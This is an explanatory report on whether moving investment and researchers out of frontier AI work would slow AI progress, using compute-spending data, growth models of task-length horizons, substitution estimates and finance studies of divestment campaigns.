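# Does moving money and talent out of AI research slow AI progress?

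## The question and the steps it depends on

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build these systems and improve them by adding computing power, hiring skilled people and finding better methods. All of that costs money. It seems that frontier AI would therefore advance more slowly if investors put their money into housing instead, or if machine-learning researchers left to work on new drugs.

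Moving money out of AI research may not slow progress, because other investors may replace it, and a drug company that receives it may spend part of it on AI. No study found so far measures how much withdrawing money ultimately delays AI capabilities, so an answer has to come from evidence on the separate steps in between.

Interest in the question comes mainly from people who think slower progress would be safer. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that people worried about AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it too quickly. Her examples of slowing included a general fall in AI funding, a halt to whole categories of work, and a shift in which "people and funding moved to other projects". She mostly had in mind a shift towards safer AI research, so applying her idea to a move into housing stretches it somewhat. She also complained that people tend to treat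 any nonzero force as unlimited and any temporary delay as worthless, so on her view the useful question is how large the delay would be.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes him as writing that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei wanted developers to slow down, which is different from wanting investors to leave. Two months after the essay, Anthropic raised about $79.4 billion from new shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

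### What goes into a frontier model

Compute is the work that chips do to train models and run research experiments, measured in operations (FLOP). The final training run, which produces the model that a company releases, gets most of the public attention but accounts for a small part of spending on compute for research and development (R&D). In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the inputs to AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the cost of final runs from the operations each model needed, the price of chips and how fully companies use them. They then compared that cost with total spending on R&D compute. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released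 to the public. These estimates have wide error bars, and they measure shares of spending. Final runs probably take a larger share of the actual operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

A developer with less money can therefore shrink its next model or run fewer experiments, and outsiders can't tell which from the size of the released model. For example, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher.

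Researchers and engineers decide which experiments to run and turn the results into better methods. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that give the same capability for less compute, which lets a developer make up for some of the compute it lacks. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. But DeepSeek was behind the frontier, and Denain and Wu point out that a company in that position can skip much of the expensive exploration because leading companies have already found out what works. DeepSeek's low compute use therefore doesn't show that the leaders could have advanced as fast on the same budget.

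AI companies spend much less on staff than on compute. Compute made up 70% of Anthropic's spending in Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, which Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* reproduces, and around 60% at MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other non-compute costs, so staff made up at most 30%. Staff may still account for a large share of progress, though AI models have started to do some of their work. Anthropic told investors that its Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

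Data is the remaining input. Developers train on human-made text, code and images, on synthetic data that they use compute to produce, and sometimes on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose.

OpenAI's computing power has grown about 17-fold in two years, according to the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Training remained expensive, so this growth had to be funded. Before that growth, some analysts expected money to matter less by now. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued a few years ago that growth in compute would soon slow because training was expensive, chips were scarce and very large models were hard to spread across many processors. It advised governments to invest in talent over computing power.

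### Who pays

The largest sums go into data centres. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and their guidance for the full year totals $720–740 billion. Only part of this pays for frontier research. The companies also serve ordinary cloud customers, and Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top AI labs.

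OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Of Anthropic's $8.95 billion bill for the first half of the year, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. The company doesn't publish the split, but *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use.

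Anthropic gets money from several sources. Customers paid it $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), and both also rent it chips. Lenders fund it indirectly, through a special-purpose company that borrows money, buys chips and leases them to Anthropic. Two such deals came to $35 billion and $63 billion. Anthropic then listed on the stock market in November.

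Developers differ considerably in how much outside money they need. Anthropic made an operating profit of close to $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. According to press reports cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and had costs of $34 billion, so investors had to cover more than half of its spending. Even the big cloud companies now need outside money. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta all spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and Meta is considering raising $95 billion, just after a sell-off in their stock.

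### What counts as diversion

Diversion means moving money or people from AI capability research, the work that makes AI systems able to do more, to some other use. Everyone else remains free to carry on with the research. A pause is a decision or agreement to stop some of that research for a time, and a ban is a law against it. Both also bind the people who would otherwise step in. If a law forbids training runs above a certain size, for example, a new investor can't bring them back. A general recession differs from diversion because money becomes scarce in most sectors at once, so no other sector receives what AI loses, and AI's customers cut back too. Evidence from pauses, bans and recessions therefore needs some adjusting before it applies to diversion.

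The effect on AI progress depends as much on where the money and talent go as on their leaving AI research. Housing is an example of a sector that uses little machine learning. A housebuilder spends money on land, materials and wages, and little of it reaches AI developers.

Drug discovery is the example here of a sector that uses a lot of AI. A company that uses machine learning to search for new molecules rents chips, buys access to models and trains people who may later join an AI lab. Work in such a sector can also advance machine learning itself. CSET gave the example of AlphaFold, which made great progress on a long-standing problem in biology without record amounts of compute.

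Money and talent can also move into applied machine learning, where the effect on AI progress is hardest to assess. An engineer who leaves a frontier lab to build a fraud detector or a legal assistant on top of existing models counts as diverted from capability research. The new employer probably pays a frontier lab for its models, which sends some money back, but it also competes for the same engineers and chips, which raises the lab's costs.

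### The four steps

Moving money out of AI can slow frontier progress only if it first reduces what AI developers spend, and often it won't. If someone sells Anthropic shares on the stock exchange and buys a block of flats, Anthropic loses no money, because another investor has paid for the shares. Similarly, in a public offering, the company receives nothing from the shares that existing holders sell, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). Investors directly reduce a developer's funding only when they refuse to buy new shares or to lend, though heavy selling also lowers the price of the next new shares.

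A developer can also spend its savings. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. That would pay for almost three years of compute at the third-quarter rate, even with no revenue. But Epoch AI finds that the company's compute spending grows fourfold a year, and at that pace the cash would last about five quarters. Competition gives managers a reason to use such reserves. *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026) describes big technology companies that keep buying chips while their share prices fall, because they regard capacity as the main source of their advantage.

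Next, lower spending must mean less compute or fewer staff. Contracts can delay this. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, and it owes Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. But it can leave a contract with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion on 90 days' notice from early 2027. A developer that suddenly ran short of money would probably cut contracts like that one first, along with new orders and marketing. If one developer gives up its chips, another may rent them, perhaps at a lower price.

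For the answer to be yes, having fewer inputs must then slow progress. How much it slows depends on how well compute, experiments, researchers and methods can substitute for one another.

Finally, the receiving sector must not contribute enough back to AI to cancel the loss. The drug company's contributions include its chip orders and model subscriptions, the methods it publishes, and the people it trains.

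### The accounting rule

A line of arithmetic holds the money that others replace and the money that comes back:

Net loss to AI = D × (1 − replacement share − return share)

D is the amount of money diverted, for instance in dollars a year, counting only money that would otherwise have gone to AI capability research. Krakovna (2018) argued in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* that work on AI's present harms and work on its long-term risks did not compete for a "fixed pie of funding". Funding for both was growing, with little overlap, because the donors behind the long-term work would have given little to work on present harms. So for those two fields D was close to zero. For the same to be true of AI and housing, people who invest in one would have to be unlikely to invest in the other. That looks doubtful in 2026, since Anthropic sells its shares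 to a public that could buy a housebuilder's instead. Growth in AI funding doesn't show that D is zero, because funding can rise every year and still be lower than it would have been without the diversion.

The replacement share is the fraction of D that other investors replace. For one small investor it may be close to 1. Anthropic had expected to sell its shares at $70 to $78, but it priced them at $83 and they opened at $111.50, so if a fund stayed away on principle, another buyer almost certainly took its place. The replacement share should fall as D grows, because the remaining investors wanted the stock less.

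The return share is the part of the diverted spending that comes back to AI development through the receiving sector. A dollar of sales leaves less for research than a dollar of new investment, because the developer has to spend some of it serving the customer. According to Tom's Hardware's figures, Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, up from 2 cents a year earlier. A drug company buying the same service in both years would have returned almost nothing to research in 2025 and a good deal in 2026, though these are averages and one extra customer could leave more or less. Returns in kind, such as a better chip or a trained engineer, need a monetary value before they can be counted. One reasonable value is what AI developers would have paid to get the same benefit themselves.

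AI loses funding if the two shares add up to less than 1, breaks even if they add up to exactly 1, and gains funding if they add up to more. The table shows a $10 billion diversion, with shares chosen to illustrate the arithmetic, not as estimates.

| Destination | Replacement share | Return share | Net effect on AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Housing | 0.60 | 0.05 | loses $3.5 billion |
| Drug discovery | 0.60 | 0.25 | loses $1.5 billion |
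| Applied machine learning | 0.60 | 0.50 | gains $1.0 billion |

The rule also works for people, with D measured in years of researchers' work, though a less capable replacement counts as less than one person. In either form, it gives the resources lost but not the time lost. A loss of $3.5 billion is about half a per cent of what the four big cloud companies plan to spend on capital projects in 2026, but more than a third of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter, so its effect depends heavily on whose budget it comes from.

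## What growth models say about less compute and fewer researchers

AI developers lost $3.5 billion in the housing example. Estimating how long that loss would delay AI progress requires a model that links the resources going into AI research to the resulting capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built one in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* to estimate how much AI progress would slow if compute grew more slowly than it has. The calculation doesn't depend on why compute growth slows, so it also covers money that investors move elsewhere, as long as that money would have bought compute.

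Their measure of capability is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do them. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 at about 4 minutes. GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 was about 3 hours. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months.

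### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues start by assuming that a model's horizon depends on how much compute went into training it and how good the methods were:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed for a given capability halves. Researchers call the product A × C effective compute. F can be any smooth function.

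The second equation describes how methods improve. It comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast efficiency improves, and E is the compute a lab uses for experiments. λ measures how much extra experiments speed up this improvement, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods get better.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If a lab stopped adding experimental compute, each improvement would make the next one harder and growth would fade. For growth to stay steady, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which gives:

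growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

When compute growth changes, the growth rate of efficiency should move most of the way to its new level within months, because compute grows so quickly.

The last piece is ε, the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Growth of the horizon is ε times the growth of C plus the growth of A. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then:

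growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

From 2019 to 2025, compute and the horizon both grew at steady rates. In this model, that is only possible if ε stayed constant, which makes the horizon's growth rate proportional to compute's, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too.

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of the second equation because they find it plausible that compute is the main bottleneck, and because it keeps the algebra simple. This omission rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster on the same chips.

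### The test and the forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues tested the prediction that, if ε is constant, the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute among models built with the same methods. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models suit this test because each family comes in several sizes built with nearly the same methods. A single slope for both families explained about 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark (R² = 0.906, 30 data points). The line flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the biggest one short of data. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949. The slope was 0.454, so ten times as much training compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long when methods stay the same.

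That supports only the first equation. Comparing finished models of different sizes can't show whether a lab with fewer experiments finds new methods more slowly, and most R&D compute goes on experiments. The result also rests on only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't regard it as decisive. The steady growth from 2019 to 2025 doesn't settle much either, because any two things that grow steadily for six years will look proportional, whether or not one causes the other to grow.

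Whitfill and colleagues based their forecasts on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed that the 2029–2030 growth rate continues in later years and that chips get cheaper as fast as they did from 2018 to 2025. Under these assumptions, an AI system that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. A system that succeeds 80% of the time arrives seven years later than it would on the old trend. The 80% milestone is delayed more because it is further off, so more of the progress towards it has to happen after compute growth slows.

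If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delays get longer. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allows for it, the forecast delay in reaching week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. The forecasts are therefore quite sensitive to the flattening, which 30 data points are barely enough to detect.

### Adding researchers

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers back into the model. Research effort becomes E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is the number of researchers and α is their weight. They use 0.67 for α, 0.95 for λ/β, and staff growth of 1.6 times a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Halving staff growth would cut it by the other 5 percentage points, so freezing staff numbers would cut it by about 10%.

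The appendix gives researchers a weight of 0.67, but that weight seems to belong to compute. Whitfill and colleagues took the number from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which estimated that labs spend about 67% of their research money on compute and so gave compute a weight of 0.67. If researchers get 0.33 instead, they matter about half as much.

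The number is rough in any case. Ho and Whitfill guessed that the share was between 0.59 and 0.75 and took roughly the middle. Using the budget share as the weight also assumes that labs divide their money well between chips and people. To estimate λ/β, they divided the growth rate of efficiency, 1.1 a year, by that of research inputs, using 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. (These are logarithmic rates, so 1.3 means multiplying by about 3.7 a year.) They counted only inputs at the labs, although OpenAI also uses ideas from academic research. Academic research grows more slowly, so including it would raise λ/β.

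### What a cut costs in months

If a lab loses half its compute and then grows at its old rate, the delay is the time effective compute takes to return to its earlier level. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows at 1.19 a year in logarithmic terms, and dividing by 0.454 gives growth in effective compute of about 2.6 a year. With the weights in the appendix, halving compute lowers effective compute by 0.91 on the same scale, once methods have adjusted. Dividing 0.91 by 2.6 gives a delay of about four months. Halving the staff causes a delay of about two months. If the weights are swapped back, the delay is about five months for halved compute and about one month for halved staff. These delays are calculated from the paper's parameters, and Whitfill and colleagues don't report them.

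The same steps give a rule for a cut of any size:

delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − cut)) / d

For compute alone, d is 2.0 with the published weights and 1.6 with the swapped ones. When compute and staff fall together, d is 1.3 with either set of weights. This is about the yearly growth rate of OpenAI's compute, as expected, because a lab that shrinks in every respect is delayed by roughly the time it takes to grow back. Each range in the table covers both sets of weights.

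| Lasting cut | Compute only | Staff only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.6–0.8 months | 0.2–0.3 months | 0.9 months |
| 25% | 1.7–2.2 months | 0.4–0.8 months | 2.6 months |
| 50% | 4.2–5.2 months | 1.0–2.0 months | 6.2 months |
| 90% | 14–17 months | 3–7 months | 21 months |

The delays are short because compute has grown so fast. A lab that nearly quadruples its compute every year makes up a 10% loss in about a month.

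The $3.5 billion loss in the housing example might lower R&D compute by about half a per cent if it were spread over the whole industry. If compute stayed that much lower, AI progress would be delayed by about a day. If the whole loss fell on Anthropic, which was spending about $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter, its compute would drop by about 9% and its progress would be delayed by two to three weeks. The frontier would be delayed less, since OpenAI and Google would continue as before.

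A lab can also choose what to cut. If OpenAI lost half of its R&D compute but kept its final training runs at full size, compute for experiments would fall by 56%, since final runs take only about a tenth of the spending. With the swapped weights, the delay would then shrink from about five months to two and a half. The parameters probably understate how much experiments contribute, which would make the delay longer than this. Labs would be unlikely to spend nine-tenths of their R&D compute on experiments that mattered so little.

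Each of these delays stays the same length over time. A lab that stays 50% below its old path is about six months behind both next year and in ten years. If the money comes back, most of the delay disappears.

A lower growth rate, by contrast, causes a delay that grows over time. If compute growth halves, the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. A horizon four doublings away then arrives 28 months late, and one eight doublings away arrives 56 months late. This is why a slowdown that begins around 2028 can produce a delay of seven years. Lowering the growth rate by moving money is also much harder, because investors would have to withhold a larger share of compute each year. Halving OpenAI's growth of 1.3 a year means withholding 48% of the compute the lab would otherwise have had after one year, and 73% after two.

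A single cut could still slow growth somewhat by reducing the lab's income. A lab with a weaker model sells less and attracts less investment, so it can buy less compute for the next model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues include this loop in a model of AI progress in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), but they found no good estimate of how much a lab's budget depends on its capabilities. Whitfill and colleagues leave the loop out, so the table may understate the effect of a cut.

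### Progress since 2024

Recent models have improved faster than the seven-month doubling. By Lee's figures, OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling every three and a half months. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, and Lee warns that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. Even the low end of 5 hours would mean a doubling time of less than five months.

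If the horizon grew strictly in proportion to compute, compute growth would have had to speed up to about 13-fold a year to halve the doubling time. The 17-fold growth in OpenAI's computing power over two years is about fourfold a year. Worldwide, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. So compute doesn't explain the faster trend, and strict proportionality looks wrong for this period.

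Better methods could explain the extra speed. Ho and Whitfill suggest that reasoning models, which o1 introduced, may have sped up algorithmic progress. AI systems may also have begun to do a useful share of the research. The effect of diversion depends on the cause. If some source of ideas outside the labs doubled the growth of effective compute, a given cut would delay progress by half as many months as in the table. If the extra speed comes from AI systems that run on the labs' own chips, a cut in compute would slow them too, so the delay would not necessarily shrink.

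Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizon is a misleading measure of useful capability. METR's tasks have clear goals and answers that a program can check, while real research is messier. Using data from inside OpenAI, he finds that the length of tasks its AI systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, compute growth added less to useful capability than the horizon suggests, and delays measured in horizons don't translate directly into delays in real research.

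Losing compute could also slow progress more than the table shows. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining methods improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Some improvements apparently help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which better methods help only up to a limit set by training compute. A lab whose compute stopped growing would then stop improving, however good its ideas were.

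### Can people make up for missing compute?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily a lab can make up for a shortage of chips with more researchers, or a shortage of researchers with more chips. The two are substitutes when σ is above 1, but when it is below 1, each limits what the other can do. At zero, extra chips are useless without more researchers. The appendix model, and so the table, sets σ to 1, the boundary between these two cases.

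Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the labs bought far more of it per employee. Using raw compute, they got a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes. But models also grew, so an experiment near the frontier now takes more compute. When they counted frontier-sized experiments instead of raw compute, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

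Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two results, and their data give little basis for choosing. They have only 27 yearly observations, and the headcounts include sales and operations staff. Lacking better data, they assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. That is hard to reconcile with how little of OpenAI's R&D compute spending goes on final training runs, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

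The effect of researchers leaving depends heavily on which estimate of σ is used. Suppose compute makes up two-thirds of research spending and half the researchers leave. Research effort falls by 18% if σ is 2.58, by 20% if it is 1, and by 50% if it is zero. With σ at zero, the delay is about three months instead of one, and it would probably grow, because staff numbers rise more slowly than compute. Halving compute instead reduces research effort by 35%, 37% or 50% respectively, so the effect depends less on σ.

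AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said researchers can save compute by catching subtle bugs, stopping hopeless experiments early and testing ideas at smaller scale. Some thought these savings would be small. Small-scale tests help only if their results hold for large models, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates also differ on this point. A lab with many good researchers and few chips can keep making progress if the results hold, but otherwise it has to wait for compute.

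In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare two hypothetical AI labs with the same total compute. One is a normal frontier lab with 4,000 staff and a year to work. The other has 800 staff, none better than today's median researcher, and only a week. They guess that the second lab would make at most a tenth of the first lab's progress. They argue that if losing labour reduces progress that much, adding huge numbers of fast automated researchers should increase it a lot. Their best guess is a 20-fold speed-up.

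Only the slow lab is relevant to diversion. It has 1/250th of the normal lab's labour. With a σ of 1 and a weight of 0.33 for researchers, it would keep about a sixth of the research effort, before counting the loss of its best people. So their estimate, though only a guess, is roughly in line with the table. It also implies that some progress would continue even with an extreme shortage of people, as long as the chips keep running.

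Greenblatt and Lifland discuss the objection that losing researchers would slow progress more than adding them would speed it up, because labs presumably already have about the balance of people and chips that suits them. Similarly, a farm would grow much less wheat with 100 times less water, but hardly any more with 100 times more. They doubt that this matters much, because the compute available for machine-learning research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without a shortage of people stalling research. This is a good argument against a σ near zero for raw compute. It is weaker if progress depends on frontier-sized experiments, because those experiments grew along with the compute.

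A sudden loss of researchers probably hurts a lab more than a long-standing shortage. A lab that loses half its staff in a month is left with projects that nobody there understands, while one that has always had few researchers will have arranged its work around them.

### AI systems as researchers

Diverting talent matters less if AI systems can do the work of the researchers who leave. The closest outside look so far is METR's review of Anthropic, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic let METR see internal data and interview its staff, and in November 2026 METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a summary by the blogger thezvi, gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI systems doing research probably account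 for most of the speed-up.

That estimate is subjective and comes from one lab, as Globaia points out, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

An earlier METR experiment gave more modest results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR had six AI models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had competed for two years. METR estimated that each 1% gain had taken people about $2,500 worth of work. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained 1% and 1.5% on budgets of up to $10,000. Even the best model was cheaper than people only for jobs of up to about $3,300. The human cost is very uncertain, and the task is much smaller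 than work on a frontier model.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI research could keep accelerating without more people or chips. Better AI systems do more research, which produces better methods and, in turn, better AI systems. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. On their estimates, 1% more research effort eventually makes methods about 1% more efficient. Making methods about 2.7 times as efficient (one unit of logarithmic growth) adds about 6.5 points to the index. For this loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

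Cunningham and colleagues put the current figure at around 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with Claude after its models had gained 16 points, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold speedup is very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the 15% threshold, but they also expect it to be rising. Below 15%, a loss of money or people still slows AI, because progress eventually fades without growing inputs. Above 15%, progress would speed up even without new money or researchers, and diverting money or researchers could reduce the speed without stopping the acceleration.

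Compute could still limit progress. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, works through a case where labour and compute limit each other mildly, with a σ of about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That ceiling is for a given stock of chips, and a lab with less compute would have a lower one.

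AI systems may also take over some research tasks long before others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that all need doing, some of which only people can do. As AI improves, its labour gets cheaper and fewer tasks require people. Because the tasks complement one another, cheap AI labour on some can't make up for too little human work on the rest, so the people who do the human-only tasks become the bottleneck. A lab could then lose many programmers with little effect but suffer badly from losing the few people who decide what to work on. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

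AI agents that do research also need compute. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' spending on these agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. A lab that replaces a departing engineer with AI agents needs less talent but has to pay for more compute. As labs rely more on agents, cutting a lab's funding will also reduce the amount of research labor it has.

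## Finance studies: whether withheld money reduces AI spending

The delay estimates so far assume that a lab has already lost compute or staff. Selling an AI company's existing shares doesn't directly remove either, but it can reduce the company's spending indirectly. Economists have studied how this happens, mostly because of divestment campaigns against apartheid and polluting industries.

### From a share sale to a smaller budget

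*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) describes how selling shares on principle affects a company. The share price has to fall until other people want to buy. Anyone who pays less for the same future profits earns a higher return, so the company has to offer that higher return to whoever funds it next. This required return is its cost of capital. When it rises, fewer projects earn enough to be worth funding, and the company grows more slowly.

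Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and brings in $109 million a year later. If investors require a return of 8%, the future payment is worth $100.9 million today and the company should build. If they require 10%, it is worth only $99.1 million and the company should not. But a data centre that brings in $130 million is worth building at either rate, so a higher required return stops only the projects that were barely worthwhile.

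A sale also changes who votes at shareholder meetings. Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that this helps, because people who sell on principle probably care more about the company's conduct than the people who buy from them. At Meta the change in voters would make little difference, because Mark Zuckerberg controls the company regardless of who owns the other shares.

Refusing to buy new shares is more direct, but Berk and van Binsbergen think another investor will usually provide the money if the project is profitable. They expect investors to have more effect by funding projects nobody else would fund. On this view, moving money from AI to a drug that ordinary investors had rejected would greatly help the drug's development but have very little effect on AI.

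That argument depends on a large supply of other investors, which is more plausible for a few billion dollars than for the sums AI companies now want. Meta told investors that it would have to raise "hundreds of billions of dollars" over several years, according to The Irish Times' *Meta plans $95bn stock offering to bankroll AI expansion* (2026).

### How much a boycott raises the cost of capital

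Berk and van Binsbergen calculate the rise from three quantities: the share of investors' money that takes part in the boycott, the share of companies it targets, and how closely the targeted shares move with the rest of the market. A textbook model in which investors weigh average return against risk gives a formula with the same ingredients:

rise in cost of capital = P × d × (1 − ρ²) × s / (1 − s)

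P is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, and d is the targeted companies' share of the market. ρ is the correlation between their returns and everyone else's, and s is the boycotters' share of all invested money. When ρ is close to 1, the targeted shares are almost interchangeable with others, so investors will swap one for the other for a tiny discount. The rise grows with s / (1 − s) because, as s increases, fewer investors remain to hold the shares that boycotters won't.

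For the US stock market, Berk and van Binsbergen put s at less than 2% and d at about a quarter. At those values, the cost of capital rises by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points). They estimate that over 80% of investors would have to join a boycott for it to have a significant effect. In *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, published by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Berk says the increase would be only 8 basis points even using a trade group's count of ethical money, which he considers far too high.

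The textbook formula gives nearly the same result as theirs if P is 6% and ρ is 0.93. The table applies the textbook formula to a boycott of AI shares, keeping P at 6% and d at a quarter.

| Share of money that boycotts AI | Rise if ρ = 0.93 | Rise if ρ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.4 basis points | 1.6 basis points |
| 10% | 2.3 basis points | 8.5 basis points |
| 50% | 20 basis points | 77 basis points |
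| 80% | 81 basis points | 306 basis points |

AI shares may belong nearer the right-hand column, because they sometimes move quite separately from the market. Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* reports that semiconductor shares fell 27% between early October and mid-November 2026, far more than technology shares in general. Even so, a boycott by a tenth of all investors would raise the cost of capital by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

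Berk and van Binsbergen also checked their prediction against share prices. The world's largest social index fund follows the FTSE USA 4 Good index, so when a company joins or leaves the index, the fund has to buy or sell its shares. These changes had little effect on prices or on the cost of capital.

Other studies find larger effects. Advisor Perspectives' *the dubious financial impact of impact investing* (2022) describes research from 2019 on companies' environmental, social and governance ratings. Companies rated one standard deviation lower had expected returns 13 basis points a month higher, about 1.6 percentage points a year. Luo and Balvers (2015), in *Social Screens and Systematic Boycott Risk*, attribute the high returns on shunned shares to a "boycott risk premium" and argue that lawsuits, investor neglect and difficulty in trading the shares can't easily explain the premium.

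These studies compare companies that differ in many ways, so some of the 1.6 points probably has causes other than the boycott. Measuring how a company's share price changes when it leaves an index is a more reliable test, though it covers only the amount that index funds trade. For a small boycott of AI, the true effect is probably much closer to Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate.

The campaign against apartheid was a much larger boycott. NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?* reports that about 150 educational institutions had sold their shares in companies with South African operations by the end of the 1980s. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) studied how share prices responded to pressure on companies from legislators or shareholders, and to companies leaving South Africa. It found little discernible effect on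 the companies, on banks that lent in South Africa, or on the country's own markets. One explanation it offered was that the shares had passed to more indifferent investors.

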